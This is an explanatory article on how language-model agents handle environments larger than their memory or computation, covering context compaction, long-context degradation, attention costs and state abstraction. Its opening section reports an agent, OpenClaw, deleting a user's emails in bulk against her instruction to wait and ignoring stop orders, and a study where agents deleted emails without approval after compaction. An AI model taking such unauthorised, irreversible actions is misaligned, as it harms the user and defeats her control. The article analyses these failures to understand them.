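# How an AI agent should respond when its environment exceeds its representational capacity

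## What it means for an environment to exceed an agent's capacity

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its environment, the surroundings in which it acts, and chooses an action. Many agents now in use consist of a language model, which reads and writes text, and a program that calls the model in a loop and carries out the actions it selects, such as opening a file or sending an email. An environment nearly always holds more than the agent can take in, remember or work out, and people who build and study agents disagree about what an agent should do in that case. Cyberneticists and economists had stated versions of this problem by the 1950s.

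A case from February 2026 shows this on a small scale. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, had given OpenClaw, an open-source agent, access to her email. In posts reprinted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), she wrote that she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". In a reply that appears in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she explained that this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent began deleting mail in bulk. The orders to stop that she sent from her phone had no effect, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it. By her account, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which replaces everything the agent has accumulated with a shorter version, and that version no longer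 contained her instruction to wait.

That explanation is Yue's own, and no independent finding supports it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to her and describes only attempted deletions. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated summary of news reports, reports the loss of hundreds of emails but does not mention compaction. A leftover instruction is another possible cause. Before the accident, Yue had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but she thought she might have missed one.

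The mechanism she described does occur. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave an agent a mailbox and nearly the same instruction, then compacted its record once this passed 100,000 tokens (a token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one). In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The instruction had been lost in compaction in 75 of the 100 sessions, including 28 of those 30. Yue's instruction was also of a kind that compaction is more likely to drop. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that, in real coding sessions, compaction drops instructions on how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than specifications of what to build. These findings make her explanation plausible, though they don't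 prove what happened to her inbox.

### Four limits

An environment can exceed an agent's capacity in at least four ways, and a fix for one may not help with another. Size, which differed between the test inbox and the real one, is one of them.

The simplest way for an environment to exceed an agent's capacity is for the input to be too long. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's context as the tokens it receives in a single call, and its context window as the largest number of tokens it can process in that call. The program around the model, which engineers call the scaffold or harness, has to build a context that fits. It combines the standing instructions, tool descriptions and user's message, then calls the model. If the model requests tools, the program runs them, appends the results to the context and calls the model again, repeating this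 until a reply requests no tool. The context grows with each pass.

An imaginary inbox of 5,000 emails, at 400 tokens each, contains 2 million tokens. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has a context window of 1 million tokens, so at most half of the inbox fits. If the scaffold compacts the context when the window is 95% full, a typical setting, it will do so after at most 2,375 emails. A test inbox of 50 emails takes up only 20,000 tokens, or 2% of the window, so the agent could handle it correctly every day for a year without showing what it does after compaction. An instruction to wait takes up about ten of the 2 million tokens.

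A model can use its input badly even when the input fits in its context window. Performance tends to fall as the context grows, even when the needed information is present, an effect that practitioners call context rot. A model's effective context is the length up to which it still does well enough on a given task, and it is often much shorter than the window. Even in a short context, a model may fail to use information that is present. When Wang and colleagues restated the instruction to wait in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The instruction was in the most recent message, so a larger window would not have helped.

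A third limit is calculation. A language model does a bounded amount of arithmetic for each token it writes, so a short question can require more work than one pass through the model allows. Chess is the classic example. A position fits on a postcard, but the economist Herbert Simon estimated in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that the next sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each player, can be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways. Similarly, even if all 5,000 emails in the imaginary inbox fit and the model reads each one equally well, there are about 12.5 million pairs to compare if the owner asks which emails contradict one another.

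The last limit is on what the agent can represent. Suppose an agent describes each email by its sender, age and topic, and a court has ordered the owner to preserve certain messages that no combination of those features can identify. Even with enough memory for every email and enough time to compare every pair, the agent will delete some of the messages it should keep. Theorists call the set of world descriptions available to an agent its model class, and they use the term misspecification when the true environment lies outside that set. Misspecification is the hardest of the four limits for the agent to notice because its own description of the inbox looks complete.

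### History and agent state

A small amount of formalism makes the word "exceed" precise. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, start from the history, the full sequence of actions and observations so far: *a*₀, *o*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂ and onwards. An ideal agent would choose each action by consulting all of it. A real one carries forward an agent state, *s*, and revises it at every step by a fixed update rule, *u*:

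*s*(new) = *u*(*s*(old), last action, new observation)

The agent then acts on the new state alone, so whatever the update rule left out of that state cannot affect later actions.

*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) argues that an agent works step by step because its memory and its computation per step are bounded, so it cannot keep reprocessing a history that never stops growing. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that condensing a history of 800,000 tokens into 100,000 from scratch with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes for the writing alone. The scaffold would have to repeat this for every query.

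If the agent's state holds at most *B* bits, it can take at most 2^*B* values and so distinguish at most 2^*B* histories. The number of possible histories soon exceeds this limit. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that watches a coin and predicts the next toss. With limited memory, the agent cannot store every toss, or even keep an exact average forever. After *n* tosses the number of heads can take *n* + 1 values, so an 8-bit counter, which has 256 values, fails at the 256th toss. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) states the limit more generally, as a cap on the information that the agent state carries about the history. A state of *B* bits always satisfies a cap of *B* bits.

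Under the definition that Abel and colleagues use, a language-model agent's state includes the model's parameters, the current context and any files the scaffold has saved. Disks are cheap, so *B* in this sense can be enormous. But in any one call, the model can act only on what reaches its context, which is why *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) applies the bound at the moment of choice and leaves storage unlimited. Kumar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering computation. An external memory has no size limit in principle, but searching it takes more work as it grows, so a limit on computation also limits how much information the agent can use.

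An environment exceeds an agent's capacity when histories that require different actions must share a state. Sharing a state does no harm if the same action suits every history. For example, an email agent doesn't need to remember the order in which it opened two advertisements. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* states this condition exactly. For a given query, a set of histories can share one memory state with a loss of at most ε if and only if some single action comes within ε of the best action for every history in the set, regardless of how similar the histories are.

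Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user told the agent to wait in one history and let it act as it saw fit in another. Deleting loses 1 in the first history and nothing in the second. Asking first loses nothing in the first and 0.1 in the second, because it takes a little of the user's time. If the two histories share a state, the agent has to pick one action for both. Deleting risks a loss of 1, whereas asking risks 0.1. The histories can therefore share a state at a tolerance of 0.1, provided that the agent asks, but not at 0.05.

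Other theorists have proved the converse. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) shows that if a policy treats two histories alike when the right choice differs sharply between them, it must err on at least one. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) shows that where two environments look the same at some point but require incompatible actions, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must reach that point with different memories. An agent can be at such a point just after compaction, when its mailbox and a message telling it to continue look the same whether or not the user had told it to wait.

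The number of bits an agent needs to represent an inbox depends on what it may have to do with the emails. *Poincaré Meets Bellman* (2025) includes a short proof that an agent needs at least *n* bits to store *n* independent yes-or-no facts if someone may later ask for any of them and every answer must be right. With fewer bits, two of the 2^*n* possible combinations would share a state even though they differ in at least one answer. If the only question about each of 5,000 emails is whether to keep it, 5,000 bits (625 bytes) are enough. If the owner may ask about any detail of any email, the requirement approaches the size of the full text.

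By this standard, Yue's inbox may not have exceeded her agent's capacity. The emails were too many for one context, if her account is right, but the instruction to wait was only a few words long and would have fit in a summary of almost any length. The agent's update rule lost the instruction, but a different rule would have kept it.

### Ashby and Simon

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave an earlier version of the counting argument in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), using a game played on a table of letters. One player, D (for disturbance), picks a row. The other, R (for regulator), sees the row and picks a column, and the letter where they cross is the outcome. R tries to keep the outcome the same. No letter occurs twice in the same column, so R needs a different column for each row in which it produces the same outcome. With three columns, R can produce the same outcome for at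 most three rows, so a table of nine rows leaves at least three different outcomes, however well R plays. Measured in logarithms, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of R's responses. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. An agent whose state distinguishes 2^*B* histories can respond to them in at most 2^*B* ways, so *B* bits of state can cancel at most *B* bits of disturbance.

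Later writers often shorten the law to the claim that a controller needs at least as much variety as its environment. Heylighen and Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, point out that this is false in general, because some disturbances die away without any response. Their example is a bacterium, which survives in a complicated world although it can only increase or decrease its random movement. Ashby also considered tables in which the outcomes vary less than the disturbances even when R always makes the same move. An agent can still cope with an environment that has more situations than the agent has states, for much the same reason that histories can sometimes share a state.

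Simon approached the question from economics, where theory assumed that people had ample knowledge, stable preferences and the skill to calculate the best option. He wanted a theory of choice compatible with the information and computing power that real organisms have. In *Rationality, bounded* (2008), he summarized the idea as rational choice that takes account of the decision-maker's limits of both knowledge and computation. In 1955, he proposed that the decision-maker should simplify. A person selling a house can set an acceptable price, say $15,000, and take an offer that meets it, without ranking every offer that might arrive. A chess player can look for a move that leads to a clearly won position and examine only the replies that bear on it. In two positions that Simon tried, this cut the 10²⁴ variations to fewer than 100.

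Simon also observed that the classical theory does not allow for unanticipated consequences, since it requires the chooser to specify every outcome in advance. His own remedy, simplifying the problem until it is manageable, does not remove that difficulty, because the chooser may leave out something that turns out to matter.

### Seven responses

The most direct response is to enlarge the context window so that the model could process all 2 million tokens of the inbox in one call. With abstraction, the agent stays the same size and treats situations as the same when their differences do not affect the decision, for example by reducing each email to a single keep-or-delete mark. With summarisation, the scaffold replaces the accumulated context with a shorter text, and the agent continues from it. Retrieval keeps the emails in storage and adds selected ones to the context when a question requires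 them. A scaffold can also divide the task, giving 1,000 emails to each of five model calls and combining the results. An agent that continues to learn keeps revising what it retains while it operates and discards what is no longer useful. The agent can also pause and ask for help, or hand the decision to a person or a more capable system.

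## Giving the agent a longer context

Shortening a history requires choosing what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need. A long enough context avoids that choice because the whole history fits, including all 5,000 emails and the owner's instruction to wait. If Yue's account is right, a window large enough for her real inbox would have prevented the compaction that removed her instruction.

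According to *Context Scaling* (2026), an agent can fail to act on existing information because the information is distorted, badly selected, or unavailable when the agent decides, or because the agent has it but doesn't use it. A context that holds the entire history keeps the original wording available and removes the need to select. The model may still fail to use what it has, and most of the experimental evidence against long contexts is about that failure. *Context Scaling* proposes that developers treat context as a resource to scale in its own right, report how much of it their systems use, and measure what each increase adds.

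Developers have been enlarging context windows for years. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro introduced a window of 1 million tokens in early 2024, and Meta later claimed 10 million for Llama 4. A longer context lets a model take in more information per call, and even Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a critical study by a company that works on retrieval, calls the use case "compelling" for this reason.

Supporters of longer contexts can also cite the computer scientist Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argued that general methods that exploit growing computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. By analogy, more computation should make obsolete any hand-written rules for what an email agent remembers. The analogy is loose because the general methods Sutton had in mind were search and learning, so his argument could equally support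 a system that learns what to remember. The benefit of a longer context also depends on how often a task needs information that a shorter one would have lost, and forcing million-token models to compact their context barely changed their scores on existing benchmarks.

### Attention and its cost

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which relate tokens to one another by an operation called attention. In each layer, the model computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process token *i*, it multiplies that token's query with the key of every token up to and including *i*, which gives one score per token. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

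*w*(*i*, *j*) = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all tokens up to *i*

Here *d* is the length of the vectors. The output is the average of the values, weighted this way, so a token's contribution grows with its score and is almost nothing when the score is low.

An input of *n* tokens needs about *n*²/2 comparisons, so doubling the length quadruples them. The imaginary test inbox of 20,000 tokens takes 200 million comparisons. The full inbox of 2 million tokens is 100 times as long and takes 2 trillion, which is 10,000 times as many. The model repeats these comparisons in every layer. Its other calculations grow only in proportion to length, so the comparisons make up most of the computation only when inputs are long.

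Memory grows more slowly but is often the tighter constraint. The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word it writes. Take a model with 80 layers, 8 sets of keys and values (or "heads") per layer, vectors of 128 numbers, and 2 bytes per number, which are the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B:

80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (a key and a value) × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

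That is about 0.33 MB for each token and about 330 GB for a million tokens, more than twice the roughly 140 GB that the model's parameters occupy. A 400-token email takes up less than 2 KB as text but 131 MB as keys and values. The model already saves memory by having its 64 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values. If each head had its own set, a million tokens would need about 2.6 TB.

Engineers have two main ways to reduce the computation and memory that a long context requires. One is sparse attention, in which the model compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. The simplest version compares it with only the most recent 4,096, which cuts the comparisons for a million tokens from 500 billion to about 4 billion and allows the system to discard older keys and values. Older information can then reach the current token only indirectly, through the tokens in between. Other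 versions select the blocks of text that seem most relevant. They also reduce the number of comparisons, but usually have to store every key and value in case they are relevant to a later token.

Linear attention replaces the growing store with a matrix of fixed size. In its basic form, the model adds the product of each new token's key and value to the matrix:

*S*(new) = *S*(old) + *k v*ᵀ

Each attention head reads from its matrix by multiplying it by the current query. With vectors of 128 numbers, the matrix holds 16,384 numbers, whether the input has ten tokens or ten million. It can store values for at most 128 keys without interference. Beyond that, reading one value also retrieves traces of others. Later designs add rules for erasing old entries, but the matrix's capacity remains finite.

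Sparse attention and linear attention both bring back the choice that a long context was meant to avoid, which is what information from the history to use. Sparse attention relies on a guess about which tokens matter. The matrix in linear attention is an agent state with an update rule, so it has the same limit as any other agent state on how many histories it can distinguish.

### Whether models use what they hold

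*Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues, gave an early warning that models don't use their whole context equally well. It found that models used information best when it was at the beginning or end of the input and worst when it was in the middle. For several years, the usual test of a long context was the needle in a haystack, in which a tester hides one sentence in a long document and asks the model about it. Models soon scored almost perfectly on this test, which encouraged the belief that they used all parts of their context equally well.

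Chroma tested 18 models in 2025 and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Reliability fell faster when the question had less in common with the hidden sentence the model had to find. Near matches could also mislead the model, such as a sentence about writing advice from a college professor when the question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate. Chroma saw no notable difference between the eleven positions it tried for the hidden sentence, so the weakness in the middle did not recur in that test. Chroma has an interest in showing that models perform poorly with long contexts, but researchers without that interest have since reported similar declines.

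A longer input can make a model less accurate even when the model can find the relevant part. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the facts for a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end, and irrelevant essays in between, then checked whether the model could recite the problem exactly. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, the same number as without the essays, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Across five models and several kinds of task, the losses ranged from 13.9% to 85%. In one case, they inserted 25,000 blank spaces into an easy arithmetic problem. The model correctly wrote that *x*₂ equals 100, then said it could not solve the problem because it did not have the value of *x*₂.

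The attention formula suggests one explanation. Because the weights must add up to 1, irrelevant tokens can dilute the weight on the relevant one. Suppose the relevant token's score exceeds every other token's by 10. Among 10,000 tokens it receives 69% of the weight, but among a million only 2%. A model can learn to produce larger gaps, so dilution isn't inevitable, but the gap needed to prevent it grows with the length of the context.

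Dilution can't explain all of Du and colleagues' results. When they masked the filler, which removes it from the sum entirely, performance fell by a similar amount. It also fell when they put the facts right next to the question, so distance isn't the whole explanation either. Their evidence is limited because the models are old, the inputs stop at 30,000 tokens, and the models recited the problem in one call and solved it in another. The effect was also uneven. With blank spaces as filler, GPT-4o still added up variables perfectly at the longest length, while Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on multiple-choice questions. Du and colleagues propose having the model copy out the relevant facts and then answer from a new, short prompt. This works by shortening the context, and it raised GPT-4o's score on a long-context benchmark by up to 4%.

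Finding a fact is also one of the easier tasks an agent faces with a long history. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from two other abilities. In state tracking, the model applies a series of changes, such as edits to a file, and works out the result. In pattern learning, it infers a tendency, such as a chess player's style, from many examples and predicts a new case. The paper tests 30 models on twelve datasets, six for state tracking and six for pattern learning, with inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, and compares the results with those from standard recall tests.

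Recall held up well as the context grew. The instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 100% at 8,000 tokens and 99.1% at 128,000. Kimi Linear, which uses recurrent modules with a fixed-size state, scored 98.4% at 128,000, so attention can use less compute without ruining recall. State tracking declined steadily. Yen and colleagues put scores on a common scale, where 0 is the average over all the models and lengths up to 128,000 tokens and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 2.07 to 1.28 on state tracking, and Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 2.04 to 0.52. Most models did not get better at learning patterns, although the longer context gave them more examples, which should have helped. GPT-5.6 Sol slipped from 1.59 to 1.24, while GPT-5.6 Terra improved from 0.68 to 0.93.

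In one of the state-tracking tasks, an agent must track three balls hidden under five cups as the cups are swapped, on each of 100 tables. Each table has at most 125 possible arrangements, or about seven bits, so an agent could record all 100 tables in 700 bits, less than 90 bytes, however many swaps it saw. At 512,000 tokens, the strongest commercial models had every swap in context and still often did no better than simple guessing on this and two similar tasks. Longer reasoning helped only up to a point. One Qwen 3.5 model wrote out the swaps one at a time and ran out of tokens partway through the 817th.

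Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code, which makes the test harder than an agent's work often is. An agent with a programming tool could track the cups with a few lines of Python. It would have more trouble writing a program to track who has agreed to what over a year of emails, so it would depend on the ability that LEAPS measures. For that kind of task, a small record that the agent updates as it goes may work better than the full history.

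The arrangement of a text can matter more than its length. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models about 128,000 tokens of random words and asked them to find the one run of five consecutive words in alphabetical order. Claude Opus 4.6 found it 97% of the time. When they added eight decoys, runs of five words with one pair out of order, its score fell to 1%. When they moved the same decoys next to the correct run, its score rose to 98%. They suspect that the cluster forms a distinctive region that the model can find and then examine closely.

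Another test used shorter words but kept the number of tokens fixed, so the list grew from 26,000 words to 60,000. GPT-5.4's score dropped from 92% to 10%. Across the whole benchmark, the model most often failed because it reached its output limit, usually 16,000 tokens, before finding an answer. Much of what looks like a problem with context is therefore a problem with calculation. A larger window doesn't solve that problem and can make it worse by giving the model more to search. If the result carries over to email, eight near-copies of an important message scattered across an inbox could do more harm than thousands of unrelated messages.

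### Whether newer models degrade less

Defenders of long contexts can reply that these are faults of particular models and that newer ones have fewer of them. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, provide a way to check. They tested 26 models at eight lengths from 8,000 to 1 million tokens, on tasks that include retrieval, reasoning, memory and understanding code. For each model, they calculated one overall score from the lengths up to 128,000 tokens and another from all the lengths up to 1 million. On average, the second was 24.3% lower, but the loss ranged from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning. Successive versions from three developers show a clear trend:

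| Model | Score up to 128,000 tokens | Score up to 1 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73.71 | 58.20 | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.44 | 63.23 | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.63 | 67.77 | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.88 | 51.85 | 25.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.10 | 70.55 | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 72.96 | 62.60 | 14.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.83 | 68.52 | 12.0% |

In the GPT rows, scores up to 128,000 tokens barely changed, while the loss at greater lengths more than halved. The reply is therefore correct but incomplete. Some of the improvement may come from larger windows rather than better use of them, because Huang and colleagues cut the middle out of any input that exceeded a model's window. The overall scores also understate the losses, because one of their three components uses the same texts in both columns. On retrieval alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from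 84.96 to 49.67, even though it scored 98.32 at learning from labelled examples over the full range.

The trend is also clearer for some abilities than for others. LEAPS covers newer models than ATLAS, but Claude Opus 4.8's state-tracking score still fell from 2.04 at 8,000 tokens to 0.82 at 128,000, which is a small fraction of the context lengths developers now advertise. LEAPS includes no earlier Claude Opus, so it can't show whether this decline is shrinking too. An agent that mostly looks things up has more to gain from the latest long-context models than one that must track a changing situation.

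Training a model with a long window may also weaken its performance. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, trained small models on 10 billion tokens of long books, varying only the window length. Performance on short tests of general knowledge and language understanding peaked at a window of about 2,048 tokens and then fell, while text prediction peaked at about 8,192. The same pattern appeared at all four model sizes, from 20 million to 750 million parameters.

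Their explanation is that a model has less need to memorise information it can read. Let *I*ₖ(ρ) be the least information about a task that the model's parameters must hold for its expected error to stay at or below ρ when it sees *k* tokens. A model that sees *m* > *k* tokens can ignore the extra ones and behave like the first model, so *I*ₘ(ρ) ≤ *I*ₖ(ρ). The proof shows only that a longer context allows a model to store less, not that training will produce such a model. In a second, more direct test, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained larger models, of up to 14 billion parameters, to answer questions with eight documents in the context, and varied how many were relevant. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the correct answer, but worse when there were no documents or when the documents supported a wrong answer. This dependence on the context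 is a risk for an agent that reads text from other people, such as emails.

Developers of large models usually train with short windows first and lengthen them late, which may limit the damage but doesn't seem to remove it entirely. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that the long-context versions of two released model families, Phi-3 and OLMo 3, consistently score below the short-context versions on standard benchmarks, despite having had more training.

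## Representing only what the decision depends on

A person can predict that a thrown glass will break without knowing where each shard will land, and Abel (2019), in *Abstraction and RL*, asks why anyone would need to know that. Supporters of abstraction hold that an agent needs only a model good enough for its choices, and that a full copy of the world would waste memory and computation. The 700-bit record of balls and cups would be an abstraction in this sense, because it keeps each ball's position and drops the order of the swaps, which no later question depends on.

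Abstraction also reduces the calculation an agent must do, which a longer context does not. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) gives the example of a robot that moves objects into place, where the number of situations to consider grows exponentially with the number of objects. If each of ten objects can be in any of ten places, there are 10 billion arrangements, but the robot needs to consider only 100 if just two of the objects matter to the task.

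### Five kinds of abstraction

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, have defined this idea precisely. A state is a complete description of the agent's situation, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A state abstraction is a function φ that assigns every state to a group. If φ(*s*₁) = φ(*s*₂), the agent treats the two states as the same.

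Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, set out five kinds of abstraction that they had defined in 2006 (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of such a task). The kinds differ in what two states must have in common before the agent may merge them. Suppose an agent can keep or delete each of five emails, with these invented rewards:

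| Email | Result of deleting it | Value of deleting | Value of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 at once | 5 | 2 |
| B | 5 one step later, whatever the agent does next | 5 | 2 |
| C | A confirmation screen, then 5 for confirming or 0 for cancelling | 5 | 2 |
| D | 5 at once | 5 | 1 |
| E | 3 at once | 3 | 1 |

The values assume that the agent chooses well afterwards and that a later reward is worth as much as an immediate one. The five kinds of abstraction then group the emails as follows:

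| What the abstraction preserves | Groups |
|---|---|
| Immediate rewards and the chances of what follows | A, B, C, D and E all separate |
| The value of every action under every policy | A and B together |
| The value of every action under the best policy | A, B and C together |
| The best action and its value | A, B, C and D together |
| The best action only | All five together |

Even the strictest kind would merge two newsletters that differed only in their logos. It separates A from B because one gives its reward immediately and the other later, but that difference doesn't matter when only total values count. C can be merged with them once the agent can rely on itself to choose well, because only an agent that cancels gets less from C. D differs from those three only in the value of keeping it, which is the worse action. E is worth less than the others, but deleting it is still the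 best action.

An agent can safely store only the best action for each state if it already knows those actions, but it needs to store more if it still has to work out what to do. Suppose it must first open one of two folders, one containing D and the other E. If D and E are in the same group, the folders look equally good, and the agent may open the wrong one and lose 2. For a single decision, histories can share a memory state whenever one action suits them all, but a series of decisions requires more. According to Walsh and colleagues, planning with any of the other four kinds of grouping gives a policy that is optimal in the original task. Learning is a little harder, because if the agent preserves only the best action and its value, its estimates may never settle unless it explores by a fixed policy.

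The reduction in the number of states can be large. In one of their examples, the state consists of two coordinates, X and Y, a colour and a counter. The agent can change the colour or the counter by taking a penalty, but it never benefits from doing so. The penalty for changing the counter is always the same, whereas the penalty for changing the colour depends on the current colour. An abstraction that preserves the value of every action must therefore keep the colour, while one that preserves only the best action and its value can drop both. If the colour and the counter each take 100 values, the first abstraction reduces the 10,000 combinations at each position to 100, and the second reduces them to 1.

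The agent learns which features it can ignore by first solving a sample of other versions of the task and keeping every feature that mattered in at least one of them. Walsh and colleagues warn that this can fail if the agent has seen few versions or if the new task is unusual. For example, an email agent that practised only on inboxes where no court order protected any messages would learn to ignore the features that identify protected messages.

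### What approximate merging can cost

Exact abstraction saves nothing when no two states are quite alike. In a randomly generated task with 100 states, Abel and colleagues found no pair with identical optimal values. They therefore let the agent merge two states if, for every action *a*, their values differ by at most ε:

|*Q*(*s*₁, *a*) − *Q*(*s*₂, *a*)| ≤ ε

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts optimally afterwards. A reward *t* steps away counts for γ^*t* of its full amount, where γ, the discount factor, is below 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. An agent that plans with the merged states and then acts in the real task loses at most:

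2ε / (1 − γ)²

The proof has three steps. Merging can distort the estimated value of an action by up to ε/(1 − γ), because an error of ε can recur at each later step. The agent might overestimate one action by this much and underestimate the best one by the same amount, so a single choice can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. It might make such a choice at every step, which multiplies the possible loss by another 1/(1 − γ).

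With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 200, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 100. The bound is informative only if ε is below (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.05 for γ = 0.9 and 0.005 for γ = 0.99. An agent that looks ten times further ahead must therefore make distinctions ten times finer to get any guarantee.

Agents can do much better than the bound suggests. In a grid of 40 cells where moving up was always best, Abel and colleagues merged each row into one state, which reduced the grid to ten states without any loss. In a simulated taxi task, they could merge some states without loss up to about ε = 0.025, but beyond that performance dropped sharply. They attribute the drop to the task having a single goal, since an agent that has lost a detail it needs to deliver the passenger gets no reward. In the random task, which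 had many nearly optimal policies, the loss grew gradually. Forgetting an instruction to wait is more like losing a detail in the taxi task, because it can do serious damage even if the agent remembers everything else.

These experiments show how much compression is possible but not how an agent could find it, because Abel and colleagues solved each task completely before merging any states. An agent could instead compare immediate rewards and transitions, which it can do without solving the task. The bound for that method is much weaker:

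2ε(1 + γ(|*S*| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³

|*S*| is the number of states. The taxi task had 626, and γ was 0.95, so ε would have to be below about 0.000002 for the bound to mean anything. The abstractions with useful guarantees therefore tend to be the ones that are expensive to find.

### Models that get the values right

An agent can simplify its predictions as well as its states. To plan, it repeatedly updates an estimate *v* of how good each state is:

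new *v*(*s*) = average of (immediate reward + γ × *v*(next state))

In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) call two models value equivalent if they produce the same updates for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of value functions. The models can differ in everything else, including their predictions of what happens next.

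A simplified model that works for one goal can fail when the agent acquires another. Suppose deleting an email is equally likely to lead to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. A model that always predicts a third state, worth 5, is wrong every time but gives the correct average value. If the agent then acquires a second goal, under which the three states are worth 0, 10 and 9 respectively, the true average is still 5 but the model gives 9.

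Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that adding policies or value functions never enlarges the set of equivalent models, and that adding enough of them leaves only the true model. If the rewards are known, *m* independent policies and *k* independent value functions leave a set of at most |*S*|(|*S*||*A*| − *mk*) dimensions, where |*A*| is the number of actions. With ten states and two actions, a transition model has 180 free parameters. With two policies, five value functions leave at most 100 of them free, and ten leave none.

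Grimm and colleagues also tested the principle on agents whose models were too small to represent the environment fully. Some models learned to predict the next state as accurately as possible, and others learned to produce the right values. In a four-room maze and a simple catching game, the models trained on values led to better policies at every capacity tested, with the largest advantage at the smallest capacity. They argue that MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, owes its success to a similar principle.

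The tasks in these experiments were small, and someone had to choose the value functions in advance. One option is to use the features with which the agent already represents value, since the agent can't distinguish between models that agree on all of them. This makes good use of a limited agent, but it leaves the agent's blind spots in place. If no feature identifies the emails covered by a court order, training a model this way gives it no incentive to represent them either.

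People seem to simplify scenes for similar reasons. In *People Construct Simplified Mental Representations to Plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) had people plan routes through mazes and then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. People were more aware of the obstacles that mattered to a good plan. Ho and colleagues propose that people weigh how well a plan made in the simplified maze works in the real one against the effort of keeping more obstacles in mind. Calculating that balance directly would mean trying out plans in many simplified mazes, which takes more work than planning once in the full maze. The theory therefore describes the best simplification more fully than it explains how people find it.

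### Trading bits for reward

Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory describes the minimum error possible when data is compressed to a given size. *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, by Turner, Arumugam and colleagues, applies the theory to agents, following 2019 work by Abel and others. In the paper, an agent can retain an average of at most *R* bits of information about its state. The distortion, *D*(*R*), is the smallest gap the agent can achieve between its policy and the optimal one. The paper defines the complexity of an environment as the smallest *R* at which that gap is zero.

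If two rewards both lie to an agent's right, it can collect them by always moving right, which takes no information about its state. If one lies on each side, the agent needs one bit to know which way to go. With less than one bit, it has to give up some reliability on one side or both.

Turner and colleagues prove that the reward lost to limited capacity is at most √*D*(*R*) / (√2(1 − γ)²). This bound has the same squared term as the bound for merged states, so it is also weak over long horizons. At γ = 0.99, the distortion must be below 0.0002 for the bound to be smaller than the largest possible loss.

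They then calculated the best possible representation for a small grid of nine cells. The agent started in the centre, and its goal appeared in one of two other cells. When one of those cells was easier to reach, an agent with little capacity specialised in reaching it. When both were equally easy, it moved towards each one half the time. Agents with very little capacity did worse when the goals were on opposite edges than when they were in adjacent corners, even though acting perfectly takes more bits when the goals are in corners. Routes to adjacent corners share moves, so a coarse representation can serve both.

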